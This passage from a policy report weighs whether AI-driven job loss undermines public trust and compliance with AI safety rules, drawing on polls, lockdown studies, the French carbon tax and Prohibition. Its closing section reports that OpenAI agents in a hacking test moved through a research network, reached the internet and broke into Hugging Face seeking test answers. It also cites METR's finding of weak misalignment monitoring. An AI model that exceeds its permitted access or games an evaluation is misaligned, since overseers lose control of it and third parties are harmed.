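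Other experiments found nearly the reverse. Haslberger and his coauthors cite a 2022 experiment in which Aina Gallego and colleagues reminded people of the risks of technology. This raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating those it harmed. Battiston and colleagues describe unpublished work in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. People who see AI presented as a threat seem to think about restraining it, while those who find it useful seem to think about sharing the gains. Whether fear of job loss helps AI safety rules may depend on which of these experiences becomes more common.

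### When work is more than pay

If people turn against institutions because they lose income, governments can try to replace that income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examines why that might fail. The study, which was not an experiment, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. It was supported by Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs works.

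In his model, a worker who loses her job to AI suffers a loss of

α(M − T) + N

where M is her wage, T is what the government pays her instead, and α is the value she places on a unit of money. N is everything else she valued in the job, such as purpose, company or status, minus what she can find of these outside it. If the government replaces her whole wage, T equals M and the first term vanishes, but N remains. Suppose she earned $40,000 and the rest of the job was worth another $8,000 to her. A payment of $40,000 a year would still leave her $8,000 worse off.

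To estimate how common this is, Jacobs sorted workers by what they rated most important in a job. About a quarter cared most about pay and benefits, and the rest about purpose, community or status. He also asked what guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to quit. Around three quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth would not leave even for 120 percent of it. Most workers therefore say money would be enough, although quitting by choice is surely easier to accept than being replaced by a machine.

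Workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. In the British survey, which asked extra questions, they were also the most willing to dismantle existing political institutions. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is "rigged" to serve the rich and powerful rose most steeply in those who valued work for reasons other than pay.

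These questions measure legitimacy more directly than questions about satisfaction with democracy do. Someone who wants to tear down political institutions, or thinks they exist to serve the rich, has probably lost some of what Easton called diffuse support. The results might also help explain Giustozzi and Gangl's finding that unemployment damaged trust more in generous welfare states, since benefits there replace more of the lost wage but don't replace the sense of purpose that work provides.

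Jacobs warns that his estimates are not causal. People who already think the system is rigged may expect employers to use AI against them. His groups are also not sharply distinct, because about a third of the workers he classified had rated two or three aspects of work equally highly. He assigned those workers using a tie-breaking rule, but reports consistent results without it.

### Distrust, demand for regulation, or both?

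The evidence is stronger for public demand for intervention. A pessimistic message raised support for intervention compared with no message, and surveys show a similar link between people's existing beliefs and their support. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents saw AI as replacing workers and mostly benefiting firms. These respondents tended to favor taxing and regulating AI. They also favored restricting immigration, so a politician could seek their votes without promising AI rules.

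The evidence that AI job loss lowers trust comes mainly from the Granulo experiments. Participants clearly gave different answers in the two scenarios, but their own trust may not have changed. None of these studies reports how a single message affected both trust and demand for regulation in the same people. Distrust and demand for regulation could easily rise together, since people who blame their government for letting AI take jobs may still see nobody else who can restrain the companies.

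Such a combination would have conflicting effects on enforcement. Demand for action could protect AI rules from repeal if voters press for it and want it to include safety rules. Distrust could make people less willing to obey the rules or report violations.

The effect on obedience would probably be modest. Even if the bleak scenario lowered legitimacy by 1.2 standard deviations, Walters and Bolger's pooled correlation implies that compliance would fall only from 50% to about 42%. That would matter for rules that bind millions of AI users, but only if the loss of legitimacy persisted. The opinions that Battiston's speeches changed returned to normal within a few months.

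## Polls on whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Americans strongly want AI rules but have little confidence in the politicians who would write them. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Asked which party would do a better job, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted.

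Other polls that autumn had similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two thirds wanted more regulation and only 12 percent wanted less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans favored stricter government rules, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In the same poll, 57 percent thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54 percent thought the same of Congress.

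### Distrust of whom?

These ratings are weak evidence that anyone has lost legitimacy. A voter who complains that Congress is not serious about AI wants Congress to use its authority, so she presumably accepts that it has some. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Utah science teacher who objects that the president is letting AI companies do whatever they want. She would probably think better of him if he regulated the companies.

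Approval of a president's record is also closer to specific than to diffuse support. Distrust of both parties may go deeper, but people who distrust parties could still trust an AI regulator, as they do the police and civil service in many democracies.

Navigator came closer to asking about regulators themselves. Respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
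|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Each person had three picks, so they could include a body they had only mild confidence in. Still, about four fifths did not pick the AI companies, and two thirds did not pick the new agency. Even the independent experts were picked by just under half. But relatively few people rejected every option, so distrust of politicians does not seem to have spread to all authority over AI.

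The two most popular choices also have the advantage of being hypothetical. A federal AI agency does not exist, so it has no record of failures or lobbying for the public to hold against it. "Independent experts" sounds appealing partly because the phrase leaves out who appoints them, who pays them and whether they can fine anyone, which are the hard questions for any governance design that relies on them.

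Public trust may also depend on the level of government. Tuccille (2025), a columnist at *Reason* magazine, cites a Gallup survey in which 31 percent of Americans had at least some trust in the federal government to act in society's best interest, compared with 50 percent for state and local governments. That could help California and New York, which have binding frontier AI laws while the federal testing program remains voluntary. But the survey did not ask about AI, and people who trust their state to run schools may doubt that it can evaluate a frontier model.

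### What respondents were asked to give up

Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit rather than a drawback they must accept in exchange for safety. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

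King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April, uses the same phrase. Two thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. The question would have tested their support harder if it had mentioned higher prices or a useful chatbot being withdrawn from sale.

Respondents in these polls supported rules that would bind AI companies and place no obvious burden on the respondents themselves. None of them had to obey a burdensome rule or say whether they would. To learn about compliance, a pollster could ask small-business owners whether they would label their chatbots if competitors did not, or ask programmers whether they would delete an open-weight model after a regulator banned it. Those answers would still only be promises, and very few of the people who told Battiston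 and colleagues they would sign a petition did so.

In the King's College London survey, 22 percent of the public and 34 percent of university students said AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Respondents were predicting what other people would do, and did not say whether they would join in or would think the government had lost its right to rule. Students were also more likely than the general public to call AI positive for humanity (43 percent against 24), so people can evidently expect unrest without being hostile to the technology. Although 57 percent of the public expected widespread unemployment, 55 percent of workers were not worried about AI replacing their own job.

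Some of these opinions are probably not very firm. Only about 2 percent of AP-NORC's respondents neither approved nor disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 18 percent of registered voters in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 26 percent approved and 56 percent disapproved (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*). What people mean by "more regulation" also depends on how much regulation they think there is already. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) found in *Understanding support for AI regulation* that Germans' support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether they considered the EU's rules adequate, and on their party.

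### Why distrust might raise demand for rules

People who distrust their government can still want it to do more. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) explains this with a model in which people want regulation because they trust businesses even less.

In the model, some people are "civic" and others are not. Anyone can start a business, and businesses' earnings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Uncivic owners also harm everyone else, for instance by polluting, and the harm e is larger than anything a business can earn. Voters choose between leaving business unrestricted and making owners get permission from an official. Officials cannot tell civic owners from uncivic ones, so civic officials refuse everybody. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe of 1/2, the amount that earns them the most. Only uncivic owners whose businesses will earn more than 1/2 pay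 it.

Let u be the uncivic share of the population, including officials. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners, the average person's welfare is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − ue
- with corrupt regulation: u²(3/8 − e/2)

The u² appears because a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official. With e set at 2, purely for illustration, the results are:

| Uncivic share | No regulation | Corrupt regulation | Complete ban |
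|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0 |

Regulation is a waste when only a tenth of people are uncivic, but it becomes worthwhile when about 27 percent are. When half are uncivic, even corrupt regulation is much better than none, because it keeps many harmful businesses from opening. People would then like it to be stricter still, although they know that officials take bribes.

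In the model, regulation also increases distrust. Where people expect officials to be corrupt, parents have an incentive to raise children who will offer and take bribes, so a society can get stuck with heavy regulation and little honesty. Because strong public demand for rules then coexists with widespread evasion, that demand shouldn't be taken as a sign that people will comply.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that people who expect developers to cut corners will want them regulated, even by a regulator they think little of. But in the model, a bad official still does some good because businesses need his permission and he often withholds it. Most AI safety rules require companies to test and report but not to wait for a permit, so a regulator that never read the reports would not stop anything. People who understood this might see less point in having a regulator they distrusted.

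Aghion and his coauthors found stronger evidence linking support for government intervention to distrust of other people and companies than to distrust of officials. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. They also analyzed survey answers, scored from 1 to 10, on whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility. Support for government responsibility was 0.16 points higher among those who distrusted other people and 0.20 points higher among those with no confidence in major companies. It was only 0.03 points higher among those with no confidence in civil servants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

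These differences are small, and the question is more about welfare than regulation. In formerly socialist countries, people who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, while people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely to. Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation but does not prove it.

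Harring and Lapuente (2016), in *Cooperation or Punishment*, found that people with little trust in others demand more regulation but less taxation. Such voters could insist on strict AI laws but refuse to pay for inspectors. Charging developers for enforcement, as New York plans to, avoids part of this problem. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, reports that confidence in companies affects demand for regulation differently across countries, so a pattern from Europe or Latin America may not hold in the United States.

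### A test with AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide the best available test on AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. Near the end of the survey, they rated their confidence in their national government on a similar scale.

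After controls for country, age, education, income, ideology and views on AI, people with high confidence in government scored 0.12 points higher on the regulation question than those with low confidence. The standard error is 0.08, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.28. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, or with slightly more demand for AI rules among people who trust their government. The interval includes at most about 0.03 points more demand among people who distrust it.

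Trust in technology companies is a fairer test of Aghion's argument, which relies on distrust of business. Here too the estimate runs against the theory, since support for regulation was 0.13 points higher among people who trusted the companies, although this could also be chance. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for how risky people think AI is, which may hide some of the effect of distrust, because people who distrust the companies tend to see more risk and people who see more risk want more regulation. But even without controls, the correlation between trust in technology companies and support for regulation is only 0.04, and it is also positive.

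This does not refute the theory. The survey also asked how much people trusted one another, which was Aghion's main measure, but the analysis leaves those answers out. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and careless answers make any real relationship look weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg also had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. The safest reading is that distrust of government has little effect on support for AI rules in either direction.

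Trust seems to affect whom people want to write the rules. In the study's main experiment, each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only 2.9 points more likely if government authorities developed it. The preference for government was stronger among people with more confidence in their own government.

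Respondents had no clear preference between government and the companies for regulating AI in the workplace. They had just read that AI might replace workers in call centers, accounting and programming, so this part of the experiment comes closest to the worry about lost jobs. Neither option was an independent body, the option Navigator's respondents liked best. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match public preferences, but they base this on earlier research, including Tyler's. Their own survey measured only preferences.

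### The 2026 midterms

People can act on their concerns about AI in elections, but more of them prioritize the cost of living. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition or illegal immigration. When Navigator asked people that month to choose the five issues that most needed the attention of the president and Congress, only 21 percent included AI, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. AI's share had tripled since December 2025, bringing it level with crime and taxes. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) had also found in July that the economy came first.

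Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AP-NORC poll had given little reason to expect a larger effect, since almost equal shares of Americans trusted each party to handle AI better, and voters who feared AI but trusted neither party on it had to choose on other grounds.

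Transformer reported that in the election, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups favoring safety did well. It said this made strong federal legislation much more likely, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature. Legislators may worry that AI could decide the next election even if they don't believe it decided the last one. So far, public distrust of politicians has coincided with growing political support for AI rules. But Americans voted with unemployment at about 4 percent. If Congress had to deal with mass layoffs, voters might want jobs and cash much more urgently than safety tests.

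## Past rules enforced during economic hardship

No AI safety rule has yet been in force during mass unemployment, but other protective rules have come under economic strain. Examples include COVID-19 stay-at-home orders, France's carbon tax, and Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933.

### Trust and the first lockdowns

Most European governments issued stay-at-home orders within a few days of each other in March 2020, and phone location data showed how far people complied. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) combined Google's location data for 233 regions in 19 countries with a 2016 survey of trust in politicians. Because the survey came before the pandemic, governments' handling of the virus cannot have influenced the answers.

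Until mid-March, people in more trusting regions travelled about as much as people in less trusting ones. After the lockdowns began, people in more trusting regions made fewer trips for work and leisure than those in less trusting regions and spent more time at home. Visits to grocery stores and pharmacies, which the rules mostly allowed, hardly differed.

The effect of trust was small. Where the share of trusting residents was ten percentage points higher (one standard deviation), visits to shops and places of recreation fell by roughly a further 2 percent, or less than one percentage point of normal movement. By comparison, making national rules ten points stricter on a 100-point index reduced such visits by about five percentage points. Trust mattered more where the rules were stricter. Small differences can still save lives when infections multiply. Bargain and Aminjonov roughly estimate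 that one standard deviation more trust would have prevented about 4,400 of Europe's 90,000 deaths by mid-April.

Some of this effect may not be due to trust. High-trust regions may have more office workers who can do their jobs from home, and the analysis controls for unemployment and population density but not for occupation. It also compares places where trust had long differed, so it doesn't show what happens when trust suddenly falls.

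### Who could afford to stay home

Obeying a lockdown cost some people much more than others. Wright, Sonin and colleagues (2020), in *Poverty and Economic Dislocation Reduce Compliance with COVID-19 Shelter-in-Place Protocols*, describe the choice with a simple model. A person who stays home lives on her income, w. If she goes out to work anyway, she gains an extra amount r, after allowing for any fines, but she may catch the virus. The chance of that is θ and the harm to her is H. An extra dollar matters less to people who already have more, so the model values money by its logarithm. She stays home if

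ln(w + r) − ln(w) ≤ θH

Suppose θH is 0.25 and going out brings in an extra $500 a month. For a woman with $5,000 a month, the left side is 0.10, which is below 0.25, so she stays home, but for a woman with $1,000 it is 0.41, so she goes out. The two may have the same opinion of the government and the same fear of the virus. The poorer woman would obey if she had at least $1,760 a month, so a monthly payment of $800 would keep her home, even if it didn't depend on her obeying.

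Wright and colleagues tested this with phone data from American counties, which came under stay-at-home orders at different times. In their main estimate, an order reduced movement by about 3 percent in counties with below-median incomes and about 5 percent in richer ones. The gap was wider in a day-by-day comparison, where movement fell by 8.5 percent in the richer counties the day after an order began but did not detectably change in the poorer ones. Differences in unemployment, population density, or support for Donald Trump did not account for the gap.

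Poorer countries had a similar pattern. *Gimme Shelter. Social Distancing and Income Support in Times of Pandemic* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Bernard, 2021) covers 729 regions of Africa, Latin America and Asia. During stay-at-home orders, travel to work fell by about five percentage points less in poorer regions than in richer ones in the same country. *A Tale of Two Pandemics* found that in Peru, poor and informal workers were less likely to support a strict lockdown, and people of low social status were more willing to go out to work. The study attributes this partly to overcrowded housing and poor internet access, which made confinement harder to bear.

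Unlike some other studies, *Economic Stressors, COVID-19 Attitudes, Worry, and Behaviors among U.S. Working Adults* found that the most economically secure workers did not follow official health recommendations any better than others. Income may matter less for recommendations that people can follow without losing pay, such as washing hands.

Most of this research cannot distinguish people who could not afford to obey from people who had stopped accepting the government's authority. Volunteers interviewed for *Community health volunteers’ experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic in Kiambu county, Kenya* described both, saying that hardship left people unable to buy masks and made them feel that the government had abandoned them.

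### Paying people to comply

Several studies suggest that giving people money helped them obey, as expected if poverty had been an obstacle. In the spring of 2020, the US government sent most adults up to $1,200 each, but some people received it weeks before others. Wright and colleagues found that movement fell by about 1.1 percent for each additional dollar per resident that had reached a county. This rate cannot hold for larger sums, since $100 per resident would then stop all movement, so the study is better evidence that payments helped than of how much they helped.

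In Aminjonov and colleagues' study, income support closed about two thirds of the gap between poorer and richer regions. The benefit was clear in Africa but not in the Middle East and Asia. Governments that could afford to pay people may also have been better at reaching poor regions in other ways.

An Italian program provides the best evidence that fairness mattered as well as need. In late March 2020, after thefts from supermarkets in poorer areas, the government gave towns €400 million for food vouchers. Every town received about €5.30 per resident. Towns with average incomes below a threshold also received roughly €0.58 more per resident for each €1,000 they were below it. Deiana, Geraci and colleagues (2022), in *Can relief measures nudge compliance in a public health crisis?*, looked for a matching change in movement at that threshold. Movement had fallen by 60 percentage points on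 average, and they estimate that each extra €0.58 per resident reduced it by another three points.

Such a small sum could hardly have replaced anyone's wages. Even if a town had given all of it to the poorest twentieth of its residents, each would have received less than €12. Deiana and colleagues conclude that people obeyed more because the government's response seemed fairer. They found a significant effect only in towns with a strong civic culture, where people should be more inclined to return the government's goodwill. But they measured only movement and didn't ask people about fairness. An effect this large from 58 cents is also surprising enough that it needs to be replicated elsewhere.

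*Public conformism with health regulation is crumbling* (Bodas, Wine and Peleg, 2023) reports on Israeli surveys that tracked trust and willingness to comply for nearly two years. The surveys asked samples of about 500 adults whether they would quarantine if a medical officer told them to, with and without compensation for lost wages.

| | February and March 2020 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the health ministry's instructions | 53%, then 75% | 25% |
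| Would quarantine with compensation | Nearly 100% | 81% |
| Would quarantine without compensation | 60–70% | 38% |

In the last survey, three quarters of Israelis lacked strong trust in the instructions, yet four fifths said they would still obey if someone covered their wages. Fewer than two fifths said they would obey without compensation. People who trusted the instructions were more willing to comply, but trust does not explain the whole decline in willingness. After Bodas and colleagues controlled for trust and other differences, the odds that a person would quarantine unpaid were still 3.7 times higher in March 2020 than in January 2022. The decline may also reflect that by 2022 most people had already been through quarantine, vaccines were available and the virus had become milder. The surveys measured only what people said they would do, not whether they complied.

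The pandemic rules therefore lost force mainly because people disobeyed them, and the clearest cause was that some people could not afford to obey. Political support for the rules also weakened in some places. In Israel, the government that took office in 2021 resisted calls for a fourth national lockdown, although vaccines gave it a better reason to refuse than the previous government had.

### An adviser breaks the rules

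Official misconduct damaged trust quickly in Britain. On 22 May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 420 kilometers to his family's estate during lockdown with his child and his wife, who was suspected of having COVID-19. He did not resign, and the government defended him.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used about 220,000 survey responses from 40,000 people to track public confidence after the Cummings affair. In England, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in four days, according to The Sunday Post. It had not recovered by mid-June. Confidence did not fall similarly in Scotland and Wales, where people rated their own governments, and confidence in the health service also held up. The affair therefore probably caused the fall, though a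 commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought it might have been a "last straw", because trust in England was already lower.

It is much less certain whether people then broke the rules more often. Adherence was already declining across Britain, and the gap between England and the rest of Britain widened over the next three weeks. But England had begun to ease its lockdown earlier in May, while Scotland and Wales kept theirs, which could have widened the gap without Cummings. In *Has there been a “Cummings effect“ on lockdown compliance?*, Calcea (2020) reported from Apple's phone data that driving and walking increased sharply during the affair, but warned that a causal link was hard to prove. De Montfort University's press release *Fewer people following lockdown guidance since Dominic Cummings story broke* relied on a follow-up survey of only 200 people.

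Misconduct can even make some people more careful. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Those who thought it was acceptable to bend the rules complied less and also tended to believe that people in power bent them. But people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to keep their distance from others. At least 90 percent of participants said they usually kept their distance in every situation the survey described.

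Jackson and colleagues also found that belief in the legitimacy of the law predicted compliance in June but not in April or May. They suggest that legitimacy may matter more when rules become complicated and people have to judge for themselves what is allowed. Frontier developers are in that position whenever they decide how much testing is enough.

### A tax that could have paid most people

France planned to raise its carbon tax from about €45 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2018 to €55 in January 2019, with further increases to follow. In November 2018, protesters in the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry began blocking roads over fuel prices and the cost of living. Within weeks, the government dropped the January increase.

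Sharing the revenue equally can make such a tax fairer. If seven of ten households each pay €100 a year in carbon tax and the other three, which drive more, each pay €300, the tax raises €1,600 and each household receives €160. The seven gain €60 each and the three lose €140 each. France's existing tax did not return its revenue this way, but Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, asked a representative sample of French people about a tax that would.

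According to Douenne, about 70 percent of households would have gained financially from the carbon tax policy, but only 10 percent would have supported it. People overestimated their losses, wrongly thought the tax would hit the poor hardest, and did not believe it would help the environment. In an earlier version of the study, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) estimated that correcting all three beliefs would produce majority approval.

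Accurate information corrected few of them. Opponents tended to dismiss good news about the tax. Distrust of the government could explain this, since a promised dividend is worth little to someone who doubts it will arrive. But Douenne and Fabre also consider uncertainty and motivated reasoning, in which people who already dislike a tax look for reasons to believe the worst about it. The survey took place after the protests, which may have made people more suspicious, so it cannot show how much they distrusted the government beforehand.

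The carbon tax failed because politicians withdrew it. Fuel suppliers pay the tax before drivers fill their tanks, so drivers had almost no way to disobey except by protesting against the tax itself. The government responded by abandoning its planned increases, as Douenne and Fabre recount in a summary of their work. France was not in a recession at the time. Many protesters were short of money, but the survey suggests that perceived unfairness caused much of the opposition, since so many people opposed even a version that would have made them better off.

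### Prohibition failed before the Depression

Americans were violating Prohibition long before the Great Depression. The law banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them, so each illegal drink meant a supplier had broken the law. Because nobody kept sales records, researchers have had to estimate consumption from its effects, such as arrests for drunkenness and deaths from liver cirrhosis.

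Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, but rose to between 60 and 70 percent within several years. According to The Conversation, much of that recovery came in the early 1920s, before a long economic boom had ended. Hardship therefore cannot explain why so many people broke the law, which *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes as "massively and openly violated".

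Estimates of how much Prohibition reduced drinking vary. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of Prohibition, cites a fall of perhaps 20 percent in alcohol purchases between 1911–14 and 1927–30. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, attribute a 10 to 20 percent reduction in cirrhosis to the constitutional ban. But Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. One possible reason is that illegal suppliers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations, which kept prices from rising much. Drinking had also begun to fall before 1920, when many places already had local bans, so the national law may not have caused all of the early drop.

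The Depression probably contributed more to the repeal of Prohibition than to disobedience of it. In 1928 Americans elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, but in 1932 they elected Franklin Roosevelt, whose party promised to end it. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and repeal took effect that December. Opponents of the ban had argued that legal alcohol would create jobs and bring in taxes when income tax revenue had collapsed.

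It is hard to tell how much this argument mattered. The economy would very likely have won Roosevelt the election whatever he had promised about alcohol. Opposition to the ban had also been growing for years over crime and the cost of enforcement, so the Depression may only have hastened repeal. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that consumption barely changed immediately after repeal, which suggests that the ban was no longer reducing drinking much. However, many people had little money for drink in 1934, which could have offset an increase caused by repeal.

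Prohibition therefore failed in both ways, as many people disobeyed it and it later lost political support. Established brewers and distillers mostly obeyed by closing or making other products. Bootleggers took over their customers, so officials who had dealt with a limited number of known firms now faced many hidden ones.

### Rules that bind a few companies

On the first weekend of Britain's lockdown, movement fell to 15 percent of its normal level, according to Imperial College London's *Mobile data shows high compliance with lockdown rules across the UK* (2020). The best-documented effect of hardship on compliance is that poor people could not afford to obey. This hardly applies to ordinary people under AI safety rules, because those rules require no comparable change in their behavior.

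Economic hardship could also affect AI developers' compliance. In Wright and colleagues' model, the same gain from breaking a rule is worth more to someone with less money. An AI company about to run out of cash might skip a month of safety testing that a richer competitor would complete. The California and New York laws would still cover some of these companies, since a company can exceed the laws' revenue threshold of $500 million a year and still lose money. A collapse in AI investment might threaten compliance more directly than a rise in unemployment would.

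Frontier developers also resemble France's fuel suppliers in that they, rather than the public, decide whether to comply. But a French-style revolt against AI safety rules seems unlikely, because these rules do not visibly raise the price of anything people buy each week, and most Americans say in polls that they want more of them.

The politics of repealing Prohibition in 1933 may be a closer parallel. In a deep slump, AI developers could tell a government short of money that lighter rules would bring investment, jobs and tax revenue. Data-center construction would make that argument more persuasive, and voters preoccupied with jobs might not object.

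AI rules may also need higher compliance than lockdowns to work. A lockdown can still slow a virus if one household in twelve ignores it, but if one of a dozen frontier developers ignores an AI rule, that company could be the one with the most dangerous model.

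## How AI developers and governments have behaved under the first safety rules

Frontier developers are few enough to examine one by one, but their record is short because their oldest promises to governments date from 2023 and most binding rules from 2026. Unemployment in the United States stayed low during this period, so mass job losses do not explain any disregard developers have shown for safety rules so far, or any loss of governments' standing to enforce them.

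### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple made the same ones in 2024. The promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing what they learned about risks and guarding their model weights against theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what it promised.

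The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

This does not mean that the companies broke nearly half their promises. They had agreed to report on their models' abilities and safety, but not to publish evidence that they kept their other promises, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, but these large companies may just publish more. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the promises, which gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them.

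The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers for the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The grades measure whether the experts think a company does enough, so a company that keeps all its promises can still get a low grade.

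Neither exercise had access to the companies' internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had better access for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

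Examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only that report would have been too reassured. But METR is not a regulator, and it saw those examples only because Anthropic shared them. A developer that expected a harsh review could deny METR access. And if the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, that reassurance will not last as they improve.

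### Signing the European code

Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing and following a code of practice. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

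Signing the code does not prove that a company accepts the Commission's authority. According to LawAI, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will give them "increased trust", so a company indifferent to the Commission could sign to make dealing with it easier. A company that refuses to sign can still comply with the Act, since Mätzler notes that providers may meet its requirements in another way. Meta remained bound by the Act after refusing, but its refusal was still an unusually public rejection of a regulator's approach by a major AI developer.

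### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service they could reach, and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

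OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California's SB 53 did not cover it, because the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the gap a mistake.

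OpenAI did report the hack to the European Commission's AI Office. Its record on other incidents is patchier:

| Incident involving OpenAI's agents | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes |
| Flooding of RubyGems, a registry of software packages, May 2026 | No |
| Use of a German-language wiki as a message board | Accounts conflict |
| Breach of an Australian government health portal, June 2026 | OpenAI has not said |

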